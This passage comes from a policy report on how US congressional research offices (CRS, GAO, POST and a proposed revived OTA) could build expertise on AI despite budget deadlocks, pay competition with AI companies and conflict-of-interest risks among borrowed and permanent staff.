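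None of these budgets was settled by late November. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described talks as deadlocked before a deadline of 11 December and said some Democrats wanted only a temporary extension into 2027. Temporary extensions usually hold spending near the previous year's level, so new posts have to wait.

Demand will probably rise in the meantime. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming Democratic committee chairs who have promised to investigate AI companies. If GAO starts a year-long study three months later than it does now, the models it examines will be three months older when members read about them.

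### Competing with AI companies for staff

CRS and POST do not appear to publish how many of their analysts cover AI. Legis1, a website about Congress, puts the number of CRS policy analysts and attorneys at about 400, but most of them work on subjects such as tax and health. GAO's science team, projected at 175 people before the recent departures, also covers fusion, drones and medicine. Members therefore can't tell whether an office has ten people who could read a system card critically or only one. An office with only one would struggle to respond if a company disputed a finding while that analyst was away.

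The offices can't compete with AI companies on pay. Section 166 ties most CRS salaries to the civil service scale and caps pay for temporary outside experts at the scale's top rate. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* notes that the companies offer shares on top of salaries Congress already couldn't match. The companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Last year Meta spent $26 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, as much as the latest funding request for a revived OTA.

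CRS has more freedom over job titles. The law lists the fields in which it may appoint senior specialists, including technology, and lets the director add others, so Donfried could recommend a senior specialist in frontier AI without a new act of Congress. The post might attract someone who wanted to influence legislation, or who no longer wanted to work for a company that sells a product.

### Checking for conflicts of interest

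Offices can also borrow experts. POST brings in doctoral students for three months at a time. The bill to revive OTA would let it appoint people from universities, research institutes and industry for up to a year, with measures to prevent or reduce conflicts of interest. Members' own offices use fellowships and training too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, runs a fellowship in AI policy for conservative staff. It also co-sponsors a network that takes policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

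A visiting engineer may own shares in her employer or expect to return to it. A doctoral student may hope for a job at the company whose model she is describing, and might soften a sentence without noticing. An office could ask every temporary expert who pays her, what shares she holds and where she has recently applied for work. It could then keep her from drafting passages about those companies but let colleagues ask her how a model works. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would be simpler, but it would rule out many of the people who have trained a frontier model.

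Permanent staff and managers need the same checks. In May 2026, FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform* reported that Newlen, the acting Librarian, had spoken with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about using AI at the Library. Newlen said they hadn't gone into detail, and the Library has to talk to vendors when it chooses software. But CRS, which is part of the Library, briefs Congress on OpenAI, so the people who negotiate with the company should have no say over what those briefings contain.
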